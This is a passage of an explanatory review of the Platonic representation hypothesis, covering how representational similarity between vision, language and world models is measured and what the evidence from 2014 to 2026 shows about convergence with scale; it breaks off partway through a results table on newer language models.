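# The Platonic Representation Hypothesis: Do AI Models Converge on a Shared Model of Reality?

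## What the hypothesis claims and how agreement between models is measured

The Platonic representation hypothesis is a conjecture about artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots. A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers and computes its answer from that list. The list is the network's representation of the input. The numbers result from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network until it does well on a large body of data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as networks grow, their representations become more alike and converge toward a statistical model of reality, even when the networks have different designs and one learned only from pictures and the other only from text.

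The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners who have only ever seen shadows on a wall take them for the whole of reality. Here the shadows are training data, and the world that produces them is Z. A camera records Z as images, X, and a person describing the same scene produces text, Y. A vision model learns only from X and a language model only from Y, but X and Y both come from Z, so two models that capture the structure of their data well enough should end up with the same structure. Huh and colleagues liken this to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successive theories get closer to the truth.

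"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that sensors that pick up different information may limit how similar the resulting representations can become. Touch, for example, conveys the shape of an object but not its color. The paper also restricts its claim to systems trained for many tasks, because a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

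### Three claims in one

The hypothesis makes three claims, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is that two independently trained networks represent the same inputs with more common structure than chance would produce, which a single comparison can establish. The second is that models grow more similar with scale. Showing this requires a trend across many models, and a trend can level off. The third is that models are approaching a statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues define this as a representation of the joint distribution of events in the world, which is roughly how probable events are, separately and together. A similarity score alone cannot establish this third claim, because two networks might also become alike through shared training data, shared design habits or some quirk of the training method.

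An earlier paper, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021), described two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every trained network has different internals, even when two share the same data and design. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, all successful networks end up with roughly the same internals. The Platonic hypothesis goes further than the Anna Karenina scenario by claiming that the shared representation is a representation of reality.

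Researchers disagree most about what the models' representations converge to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on this point. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical paper, offers a more modest reading, in which models may come to share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, without assuming a single underlying reality. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) complain that other researchers usually cite the hypothesis in its broad, appealing form rather than the narrower form that the original experiments supported.

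### Evidence from before 2024

Two networks can give the same answers while representing their inputs differently. For this reason, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes similarity of outputs from similarity of representations. Good performance across models is therefore no evidence for the hypothesis, and researchers needed ways to compare the models' internal representations.

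Model stitching is one way to measure agreement between two models. A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The experimenter joins the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another through a small connecting layer, and trains only that connecting layer. If the combined network performs well, the late layers can use a representation that a different network produced.

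In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), Lenc and Vedaldi tried this with AlexNet, an image classifier that misclassified 43% of its test photographs. When they swapped in the first layer of a network trained on pictures of places, the error stayed at 43%. It rose to 65% when they swapped in all five of that network's convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. The error was 50% when the layers came from a second network trained on the same photographs as AlexNet. Without a connector, the error was above 99%, so the networks' raw numbers are not interchangeable. Early layers seem to compute something generic, and later layers something more specific to the task.

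Bansal and colleagues turned the method into a score, the stitching penalty, which is the error of the hybrid minus the error of the intact network that supplied its late layers. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points between networks that differed only in their random starting values, and at most about 5 points between networks that learned from labeled images and networks that learned their representations from unlabeled ones. As a control, they stitched in an untrained network, and the penalty was high. They also found that replacing the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000 improved its performance, which suggests that the better network had learned a better version of the same thing.

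A successful stitch may prove less than it seems to. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small networks a late layer of one model could feed a much earlier layer of another and the hybrid still reached high accuracy. They suspect that the connector finds a representation that differs from the one the receiving layer normally gets but happens to give similar results.

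A second line of work matched single neurons, which are single numbers inside a network. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid and colleagues compared eight vision models, three of which generate images. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded at each position in 1,600 generated images, then correlated a generator's neurons with those of the other models. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five best matches. This typically yielded around 50 shared concepts, including contours, the color red, and noses.

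The follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), counted these shared neurons in language models of up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and vision models of up to 5 billion. The count grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a network with ten times as many neurons has only three to five times as many shared ones. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no trend, so the growth comes from training. Larger models have more shared neurons, but those neurons are a smaller fraction of the total. Whether larger models are more alike by this test therefore depends on whether one uses the count or the fraction.

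### Comparing whole representations

Stitching needs a training run for every comparison, and matching neurons ignores how they work together. Looking for a trend across dozens of models requires a score that covers whole representations and takes little compute. The lists of numbers cannot be compared directly, because one model may use 768 numbers per input and another 4,096, and the order of the numbers is arbitrary. Neuroscientists faced the same problem when comparing brain scans with computer models, because no one knew which unit of the model corresponded to which point in the scan. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini solved it by comparing relations between inputs. If both systems place a cat close to a lion and far from a locomotive, they have something in common, even if their units cannot be matched.

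In the notation of the 2024 paper, a representation is a function *f* that assigns a vector, a list of numbers, to each input *x*. Its kernel is the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs:

$$K(i,j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. For vectors of equal length, the inner product is larger when they point in more similar directions. In this literature, "alignment" means the similarity between two models' kernels, not making AI safe. Comparing a vision model with a language model requires a set of *n* images with captions. The vision model produces one *n*-by-*n* table from the images, and the language model produces another from the captions. Each row corresponds to the same scene in both tables, so row 5 in one matches row 5 in the other.

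There are several ways to compare the tables. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method from neuroscience, lists the entries for all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct pairs and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(v(D_A),\, v(D_B)\big)$$

Here *D* is a model's table of distances between inputs, and *v* turns the table's lower half into a single list. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the original version used Pearson correlation to fill in the tables and Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, to compare them. With 1,024 inputs, each list has 523,776 entries.

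Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the study of neural networks, works on the kernels themselves. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) has it in a compact form:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K_A, K_B) = \frac{\langle \bar K_A, \bar K_B \rangle}{\|\bar K_A\| \, \|\bar K_B\|}$$

The bars mean that averages have been subtracted, so every row and column of each table sums to zero. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. The denominator adjusts for the overall size of each table, and the result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by one constant, leaves the score unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues rejected scores that also ignore every other invertible linear change, such as stretching some directions more than others. They proved that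 any such score gives the same value for all representations with as many independent directions as there are inputs, which makes it useless for wide networks.

### Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap

The main experiments of 2024 used a different measure. For each input, find its *k* nearest neighbors according to model A and its *k* nearest neighbors according to model B, count how many inputs are on both lists, and divide by *k*. The score is the average over all inputs:

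$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

*N*(*i*) is the set of neighbors of input *i*, and the bars around the intersection count its members. Take five pictures with captions: a Bengal tiger (1), a lion (2), a zebra (3), a locomotive (4) and a map of Bengal (5), with *k* = 2. In the vision model the tiger's neighbors are the lion and the zebra. In the language model they are the lion and the map, because the captions of tiger and map both mention Bengal. One neighbor of two is the same, so item 1 scores 1/2. Invented neighbors for the other items complete the example:

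| Item | Image neighbors | Caption neighbors | On both lists | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Tiger | 2, 3 | 2, 5 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 Lion | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| 3 Zebra | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 4 Locomotive | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 1 |
| 5 Map | 3, 4 | 1, 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The average is 0.8, which sounds impressive until one asks what unrelated models would get. Suppose someone shuffles the captions. The caption list for an item is then a random choice of *k* out of the *n* − 1 other items, so each image neighbor has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of being on it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that this is the exact expected score for independent representations without tied distances. In the example it is 2/4, or 0.5. The original test of vision against language models had 1,024 pairs and *k* = 10, which puts chance at 10/1023,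 about 0.01. The highest score there, 0.16, was thus some sixteen times chance and still a long way from 1. A score means little unless one knows *n* and *k*. (For CKA the chance level also depends on how wide the models are.)

Klabunde and colleagues list another definition, which divides by the number of distinct items across both lists and would give the tiger 1/3 instead of 1/2.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that the measure counts only which inputs are neighbors, not how far away they are. The order of the neighbors doesn't matter either. Huh and colleagues wanted a lenient measure. They argue that CKA is very strict because it uses every pair of inputs, and the precise similarity of an orange to Bill Gates may not matter. Most of the pairs CKA uses are non-neighbors. With 1,024 inputs and *k* = 10, each input has 10 neighbors and 1,013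 non-neighbors.

They openly give another reason for their choice. They tried CKA first, and it showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. To connect the two measures, they built an intermediate one that computes CKA only over pairs that are close neighbors in both models. It becomes ordinary CKA when the neighborhood includes the whole set, and neighbor overlap when all close pairs count equally. The trend became clearer as they narrowed the neighborhood, possibly because the models really do match on relationships between nearby items but not distant ones. Even so, the case for growing similarity rested from the start on a measure that its proponents chose after another had shown little, and much of the later dispute is about that choice.

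### What would follow if it were true

Huh and colleagues argue that if images and text lead to the same representation, then anyone who wants the best vision model should also train it on text, and anyone who wants the best language model should also train it on images. They cite a 2023 finding by OpenAI that training on images improved performance on language tasks, and they imagine a ratio for converting between pixels and words as training data. Koepke and colleagues report that advocates of training on language alone have instead concluded that, if the modality makes no difference, one may as well use text because it is the most convenient. The two conclusions are compatible only if the second assumes unlimited data, where either modality would be enough, and the first assumes limited data, where each adds something.

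Translation between modalities should also be easy, since a simple function ought to convert one representation into the other. This could explain why some systems learn to translate between languages, or between styles of image, without matched examples. It would also give a language model some grounding in the visual world, though not the ability to read raw pixels immediately. Huh and colleagues compare this to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. Children who gained sight after being blind from birth learned to do so quickly, though presumably not at once. Similar representations would be enough for all of this, even if they were inaccurate.

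The last prediction is that language models will make fewer false statements as they grow. This requires models to be accurate as well as similar, since models that learn from the same mistaken texts could converge on the same mistakes. Huh and colleagues make the prediction on the condition that the training data record the world fully and diversely enough, and they admit that the data may not. They expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more faithfully and exaggerate them less, which would not remove them.

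## Agreement among models trained on the same kind of data

Convergence is easiest to test among models of one modality, because they can all take the same inputs. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Their training tasks included sorting photographs into categories, filling in hidden patches, and matching pictures to captions. The other 61 were ResNets, an older design built from convolutional layers. One ResNet-50 was untrained. Eleven more ResNet-50s and 49 smaller ResNet-18s were trained contrastively, to distinguish pairs of views that belong together, such as two crops of one image, from random pairs.

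To measure competence, Huh and colleagues used the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of 19 classification tasks that range from naming pet breeds to judging the distance of a vehicle. They trained a linear classifier on each network's representation without changing the network itself. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by competence and averaged the neighbor overlap within each group, with *k* = 10, on 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a dataset of pictures of places. The overlap expected by chance is 10/999, or about 0.01.

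The groups that solved more tasks had higher overlap. On a map that puts similar models close together, the strong models form a tight cluster and the weak ones scatter. Huh and colleagues adapt Tolstoy to describe this, writing that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way." Most of the similarity scores they tried on these 78 models correlated highly with one another, so the weak trend they had found with CKA is a little puzzling.

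### What the weak models had learned from

Nine of the ResNet-50s had learned from synthetic images. Forty-seven of the ResNet-18s had learned from 47 further image sets, some realistic and some synthetic, which came from a project on training vision systems without photographs. In that project, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, generated images of fractals, overlapping colored shapes, noise with some of the statistics of photographs, and the output of untrained image generators. They trained a small network on each set and tested it on VTAB, so their scores show how far competence depends on having seen photographs:

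| Task | Best score after training on photographs | Best score after training on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes (Sun397) | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Pet breeds | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Flower species | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| House numbers | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Under the 80% rule, none of the 16 synthetic sets passes on scenes, pets or flowers, while all 16 pass on satellite images. The thresholds in the 78-model study were probably stricter, since its pool included much larger models. On one medical task, grading eye disease, every network scores 0.74, and so does a classifier given only raw pixels. The number of tasks a network solves therefore depends partly on whether it was trained on photographs. The gap also appears in ResNet-50s. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, Baradad and colleagues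 got 55.6% after training on Places-365 and 38.1% after training on the best single synthetic set.

The test of agreement also used photographs, so there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on fractals and one trained on colored squares to agree on which kitchens look most alike. The weak models were deliberately trained on different data from one another, while many of the strong ones were trained on ImageNet or similar collections. The plot could look much the same if agreement depended only on shared training data.

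Sharing training data raises agreement. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks of the same design and varied the fraction of training examples the two had in common, from none to all. CKA rose with that fraction in image classifiers and small language models, with a few exceptions among small image-generating networks. In another experiment, they kept the images identical and changed only the labels. Each image showed a colored shape and a digit, and one network might learn to name the shape while its partner learned to name the digit. CKA rose as the labels overlapped more, so sharing a task also raises agreement, independently of sharing data. These were small networks, and the experiments didn't measure how much of the trend among the 78 models comes from either cause.

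A defender of the hypothesis can fairly reply that networks trained on photographs ought to agree more than those trained on fractals, because photographs record the real world. But this supports a claim about training data, not the one about scale. The results from the 78 models don't establish whether, among networks trained on the same photographs, the better ones agree more. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, who found that larger networks trained on the same small image set, CIFAR-10, agreed more than smaller ones. That comparison held the data fixed, but it used CKA, which tends to rise with a model's width even when two models have nothing in common.

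### Same text, different starting values

Another way to hold the data fixed is to train one design several times on the same text, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five such runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It compared the models' outputs rather than their representations, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities they give to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). This divergence is zero when two models give identical probabilities.

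At the start of training, the models agree only because each gives all tokens nearly equal probability. Between about steps 16 and 256, they learn how common each token is, and agreement rises sharply. They then begin to use context, each in its own way, and agreement falls until about step 2,000, even though every model keeps getting better at prediction. After that, agreement slowly recovers. It recovers faster in larger models, as the hypothesis would suggest, while the smallest models end up about as similar as they began. Rare tokens are an exception. Fehlauer and colleagues found less agreement on them at the end of training than at the start.

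### Language models before and after training

Untrained networks can thus agree without having learned anything. Only one of the 78 vision models was untrained, so there was no untrained pair to compare. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, made this comparison for language models. They mainly used 14 models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and added models of 70 and 72 billion for some tests. They gave the models 800 problems, 200 each from mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. For each problem they recorded the representation at the last input token, before the model began its answer, and they averaged CKA over all 91 pairs of the 14 models.

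The untrained versions of the models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Neighbor overlap was also higher in the untrained models (0.592 against 0.435), so the result is not specific to CKA. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes initially similar models less alike, and that the remaining agreement comes from shared design and shared data statistics.

Untrained models score high because a network with random weights still preserves much of the similarity between its inputs. Two photographs with similar pixels usually get similar representations, and two problems that share many words probably do too, whatever the weights are. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) demonstrates the effect in vision models. Two untrained ResNets had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the CKA between a trained network and a version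 of it adapted to a similar kind of image. Correcting for the similarity already present in the inputs lowered the untrained pair's score to 0.43, well below the trained pair's.

An untrained baseline can therefore show that a high raw score is not evidence of learning, but it cannot show how much of the trained models' agreement was learned. Training may replace similarity that comes directly from the inputs with learned similarity, so the total could fall even as the learned part grew from nothing. Subtracting the untrained score of 0.864 from the trained score of 0.612 does not settle whether the trained models' agreement is mostly learned or mostly left over from the inputs. Other methods provide evidence of learning. Untrained networks did badly in the stitching experiments of Bansal and colleagues and had few matching neurons in those of Dravid and colleagues. Comparing trained with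 untrained models also does not test whether larger trained models agree more than smaller ones.

The result also depends on which layers are compared. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 between trained models in the middle layers, which is above the average for untrained models. They also divided each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They take this to mean that models encode a problem in similar ways and then work out the answer differently. But they also report 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two figures average over layers in different ways.

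#### Agreement on problems the models get wrong

Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more similar on problems that few of them could solve. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. The two largest models showed nearly the same gap. CKA between two models was also higher when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906), and it was highest when both were wrong (0.959). If models agreed because they had captured reality, one would instead expect them to agree most on problems they can solve.

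Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems lead models to spread their attention (the weight they give to each part of the input) more evenly, and that this makes their representations more alike. In the six models they checked, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved, with absolute correlations of 0.41 to 0.48. They acknowledge that these correlations don't establish causation.

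The gap varied widely by subject, from 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions to only 0.007 in the everyday problems and −0.122 in mathematics, where it was reversed. The unweighted average of these four numbers is about 0.02, much less than the 0.067 for all problems. Some of the overall gap may therefore come from a different mix of subjects among the hard and easy problems. The result for different answers isn't independent evidence, since models disagree more often on harder problems. For mathematics, Usama and Chang propose that few methods lead to a correct answer, so models that succeed must work similarly, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

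They also tested whether the models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict from one model's representations whether that model would be right was 66% accurate on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions that this kind of classifier relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. They conclude that models share information about correctness without using it. But information about whether an answer will be right can be separate from the information that produces the answer, so two models could reason identically and still give the same answers as before when those directions are removed.

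The claim that these models "disagree on reasoning" thus goes further than the measurements support. Usama and Chang compared the models' final answers and internal representations, but not the steps they took to reach those answers. They do show that two models can have very similar representations of a problem and still answer it differently, so a similarity score can't be used as a measure of shared understanding.

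### Models that predict the effects of actions

World models, which predict the next state of an environment from its present state and an action, are closer to what the hypothesis is about. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the design from *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2025). In this design, a ready-made vision network, the encoder, turns each camera image into a representation. A six-layer network, the predictor, learns to predict the representation of the next image from past images and actions. To reach a goal, a planner tries many action sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

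Li, Ma and colleagues kept the predictor's design fixed and varied the encoder. They used four sizes of DINOv2, trained on unlabeled images; SigLIP, trained to match images to text; MAE, trained to fill in missing image patches; and a small ResNet. All but the ResNet are vision transformers. They trained a predictor for each encoder in five simulated environments: two for navigation, one for pushing, one with a rope and one with a pile of granular material. The predictor with the smallest DINOv2 encoder planned best overall, so they used its state after ten passes through the training data as the reference. They then measured the neighbor overlap between this reference and each of the other predictors during training.

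The predictors with SigLIP and MAE encoders moved toward the reference in most environments. Those with larger DINOv2 encoders were close to it from the beginning, and the one with a ResNet encoder stayed far away. Learning to predict seems to have produced some of the agreement between predictors, though they may have inherited some from the encoders, which already agreed to some extent. Overlap was usually lower between the predictors after one pass than between the raw encoders, but it often rose again by the tenth pass, and the predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders over that period. When training continued for up to 50 passes, overlap rose, fell or stayed level, depending on the model and the environment.

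In a stitching test, the first three layers of one predictor fed the last three of another through a small trained adapter. With DINOv2 layers first and SigLIP layers second, the hybrid reached its goal in 90% of trials in PointMaze, a navigation task, and 62% in Wall, a harder one. With MAE layers first, success in Wall fell to 2% or less. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker planning in Wall, since an adapter cannot supply missing information. That can't be the whole explanation, because MAE's early layers succeed in 56% of Wall trials when followed by MAE's own later layers.

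Whether better models agree more is a separate question, and here the results are much less favorable to the hypothesis. The table gives success rates after ten passes:

| Encoder | PointMaze | Pushing | Wall | Overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, smallest | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | (is the reference) |
| DINOv2, three larger sizes | 0.72–0.74 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.78–0.92 | highest overall |
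| SigLIP | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.86 | rose in most environments |
| MAE | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.56 | rose in most environments |
| ResNet | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.30 | lowest overall |

The ResNet model is the worst planner in two of these three tasks and agrees least with the reference, as the hypothesis would suggest. In PointMaze, however, the three larger DINOv2 models agree with the reference most, even though the ResNet model plans slightly better than they do and SigLIP has the same success rate as the reference. Agreement seems to depend more on belonging to the same family of encoders than on planning skill. Li, Ma and colleagues describe the similarity as partly independent of planning ability.

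Prediction error does not track planning skill either. The MAE models had an error about a hundred times smaller than the DINOv2 models and still planned worse. The two errors are measured in different representations, so they are not directly comparable, but a low error evidently does not guarantee that distance to the goal is meaningful in a representation. A model can also plan well without modeling the environment accurately. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested three world models on control tasks and found that a high reward did not imply that their internal dynamics matched the environment's, particularly when they learned from pixels.

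## The Wikipedia caption experiment with language and vision models

The 2024 paper's main evidence that convergence extends across modalities comes from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Huh and colleagues gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured the neighbor overlap between the two kinds of model with *k* = 10.

The pairs come from WIT, a dataset of Wikipedia images with their texts, and later papers call the sample WIT-1024. Encyclopedia captions often leave out what the image already shows. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the captions as short and noisy. In the English part of WIT, Koepke and colleagues counted 2,716 images with the caption "coat of arms" and 2,361 with "Town hall." Perfect agreement was never possible on these pairs, because no language model could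 work out the colors of a coat of arms from such a caption.

The main comparison used language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of various sizes: ordinary image classifiers, MAE and DINOv2 models, and versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* later reused the benchmark with 12 language models from these families and 17 vision transformers, giving 204 pairs. These pairs are weaker evidence than 204 independent comparisons would be, because each model appears in many pairs and the language models come from only three families.

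### From captions to a score

A transformer produces a separate list of numbers for each token at every layer, so comparing whole inputs requires reducing these to one list per input. For images, Huh and colleagues used the representation of the class token, an extra token in vision transformers that collects information about the whole image. For captions, they averaged the representations of all the tokens.

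They had also tried using only the last token. In these language models, a token's representation can depend only on the text up to that point, so only the last token could reflect the whole caption. Yet it showed no strong sign of alignment with vision models, probably because the model uses this position to predict the next word, and the word after a caption has little to do with the picture. Another trial fits this explanation. When they put the caption into a prompt that ended just where the model would have to name what the image shows, the last token gave trends similar to those from averaging, with slightly lower scores.

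Balestriero and LeCun (2026) also found averaging better in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. JEPAs are networks that learn by predicting the representation of one input from that of a related one. They trained a small language model and matched its representations to those of a vision model. Using averaged token representations, Balestriero and LeCun picked the right caption out of 1,000 for 11.9% of images, compared with 6.1% using the last token.

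The next step is to cap extreme values. Transformer representations tend to contain a few numbers that are far larger than the rest, and these can dominate the inner product. Suppose two unrelated captions have the representations (1, 0, 40) and (0, 1, 40). The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is 0.999 because the third number far outweighs the first two. Capping values at 2 changes the vectors to (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and the cosine falls to 0.8. Huh and colleagues capped values at the 95th percentile and also scaled every vector to length 1 before looking for neighbors.

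Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so Huh and colleagues computed the overlap for every pair of layers and reported the highest score. They took this idea from Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with brain recordings. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 give 384 scores. Taking the highest of so many raises the result even for unrelated models, but Gröger and colleagues found that the trend in neighbor overlap remains after correcting for this.

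Herbst and colleagues compared every pair of vision and language layers for some newer models. On WIT, the highest overlap between the vision model DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) and the language model Qwen3-8B was 0.143, between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. Agreement appeared mainly in later layers, but the final layers never gave the highest score and sometimes fell far below it. Comparing only final layers would therefore have understated the agreement.

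They also compressed the representations, keeping only the directions along which the inputs vary most. About 100 directions preserved most of the overlap, although the language models' full representations had between 1,536 and 5,120 numbers. The overlap between the two kinds of model on these captions thus seems to fit into a small part of what the language model represents.

### Results of the 2024 comparison

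Huh and colleagues measured skill at language modeling on 4 million tokens of web text. A good model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next, and bits per byte expresses this as an average cost:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_t \log_2 p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

A model that predicts text better needs fewer bits to encode it. Dividing the bits by bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The skill score is 1 minus bits per byte, so a higher score means a better model.

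Overlap with the vision models rose roughly linearly with this score. Huh and colleagues also found that bigger and better vision models overlapped more with the language models. The highest overlap was 0.16.

CLIP models agreed with language models more than other vision models did. Because CLIP learned from captions, this suggests that the measure picks up something about language, but it is not evidence that independently trained models converge. When CLIP was trained further as an image classifier, its agreement with language models fell. Training on one visual task evidently does not bring a vision model closer to language, which fits the hypothesis's restriction to systems trained for many tasks.

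Balestriero and LeCun reran the protocol from the released code with other language models. These are some of their scores for vision models of the same size class (ViT-L):

| Vision model | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.074 | 0.084 | 0.097 |
| DINOv2 | 0.114 | 0.137 | 0.157 |
| CLIP | 0.144 | 0.164 | 0.194 |

CLIP again scores highest, and the larger language models score above the smallest. The choice of vision model affects the score more than the size of the language model does. Going from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 7-billion one adds between 0.010 and 0.023, while replacing MAE with CLIP adds between 0.070 and 0.097. The two 7-billion-parameter language models differ by 0.013 to 0.030, roughly as much as the gain from making Qwen 14 times larger, so size explains only some of the variation. The vision models learned from different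 images as well as by different methods, so the table can't show which difference accounts for the gap in their scores.

If models become alike because they represent reality better, then language models that align more closely with vision models should also do better at other tasks. Huh and colleagues tested this using the vision model DINOv2 and a wider set of language models, including OLMo, Gemma, Mistral and Llama 3. Performance rose linearly with alignment on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, performance stayed low over much of the range and rose only among the best-aligned models. These correlations are weak evidence about causes, since larger models tend to be better at everything.

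### Is 0.16 a strong score?

Huh and colleagues left open whether the score indicates strong alignment, with noise making up the rest, or poor alignment, with major differences still to explain. Chance is about 0.01 here, so the agreement is real. However, the 2024 paper lacked a realistic upper point of comparison, since no one expects two different models to score 1.

Herbst and colleagues reported several comparisons on the same 1,024 pairs. Agreement was 0.538 between two vision models and about 0.5 between two language models. The score of 0.16 between a language model and a vision model is roughly a third of that. Part of the shortfall must come from the captions, which omit much of what is in the images.

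Models trained to connect images with text offer a fairer comparison, because they are tested on the same captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that an image and its caption get similar representations. The overlap between its two encoders was only 0.199. Separately trained models, at 0.16, reach about 80% of that score. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer system of this kind, scored 0.218, but SigLIP 2 scored just 0.079, lower than many pairs of models that were never trained on each other's data.

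SigLIP 2's result shows that neighbor overlap is an imperfect measure of how well two encoders work together. This kind of training rewards a model for placing each image near its own caption, but does not directly require the ten images nearest to a picture to match the ten captions nearest to its caption. So although 0.16 looks respectable compared with CLIP, the comparison does not show how much of the possible agreement it represents.

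A text model can score higher than 0.16 with DINOv2 on these captions. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters, using a method other than next-word prediction, and it scored 0.184 with the second-smallest DINOv2 model. None of their ordinary language models, which had up to 72 billion parameters, scored above 0.154 with that vision model.

### Do newer language models continue the trend?

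The hypothesis predicts where models are heading, so models released after 2024 are a good test. Koepke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 55 language models. These were the 19 from the original study and 36 others, mostly newer, including Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. All are open models of up to about 70 billion parameters. The researchers kept the 1,024 pairs and the protocol, with DINOv2 as the vision model.

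They measured skill with six benchmarks. Two were close to the original ones: HellaSwag again, and prediction of Wikipedia text (Wikitext) in place of general web text. GSM8K also came from the 2024 study. ARC, which consists of science questions, MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and LogiQA2, which tests logical reasoning, were new. For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line to the 19 original models that predicts a model's overlap with DINOv2 from its benchmark score. Then they applied the same line, unchanged, to the 36 others and computed

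$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the measured overlap of a newer model, *â*ᵢ is the overlap that the old line predicts for it, and *ā* is the average overlap of the newer models. A value of 1 means that the line predicts every newer model's overlap perfectly. At 0, the line does no better than guessing *ā* for every model, and below 0 it does worse. An ordinary R-squared can't be negative because the line is fitted to the same points it is judged on, but here the line was fitted without the newer models.

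The results, averaged over four sizes of DINOv2, were:

| Benchmark | 19 original models | 36 newer models | Newer, base only | Newer, post-trained only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| Wikitext | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| ARC | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −3.61 |
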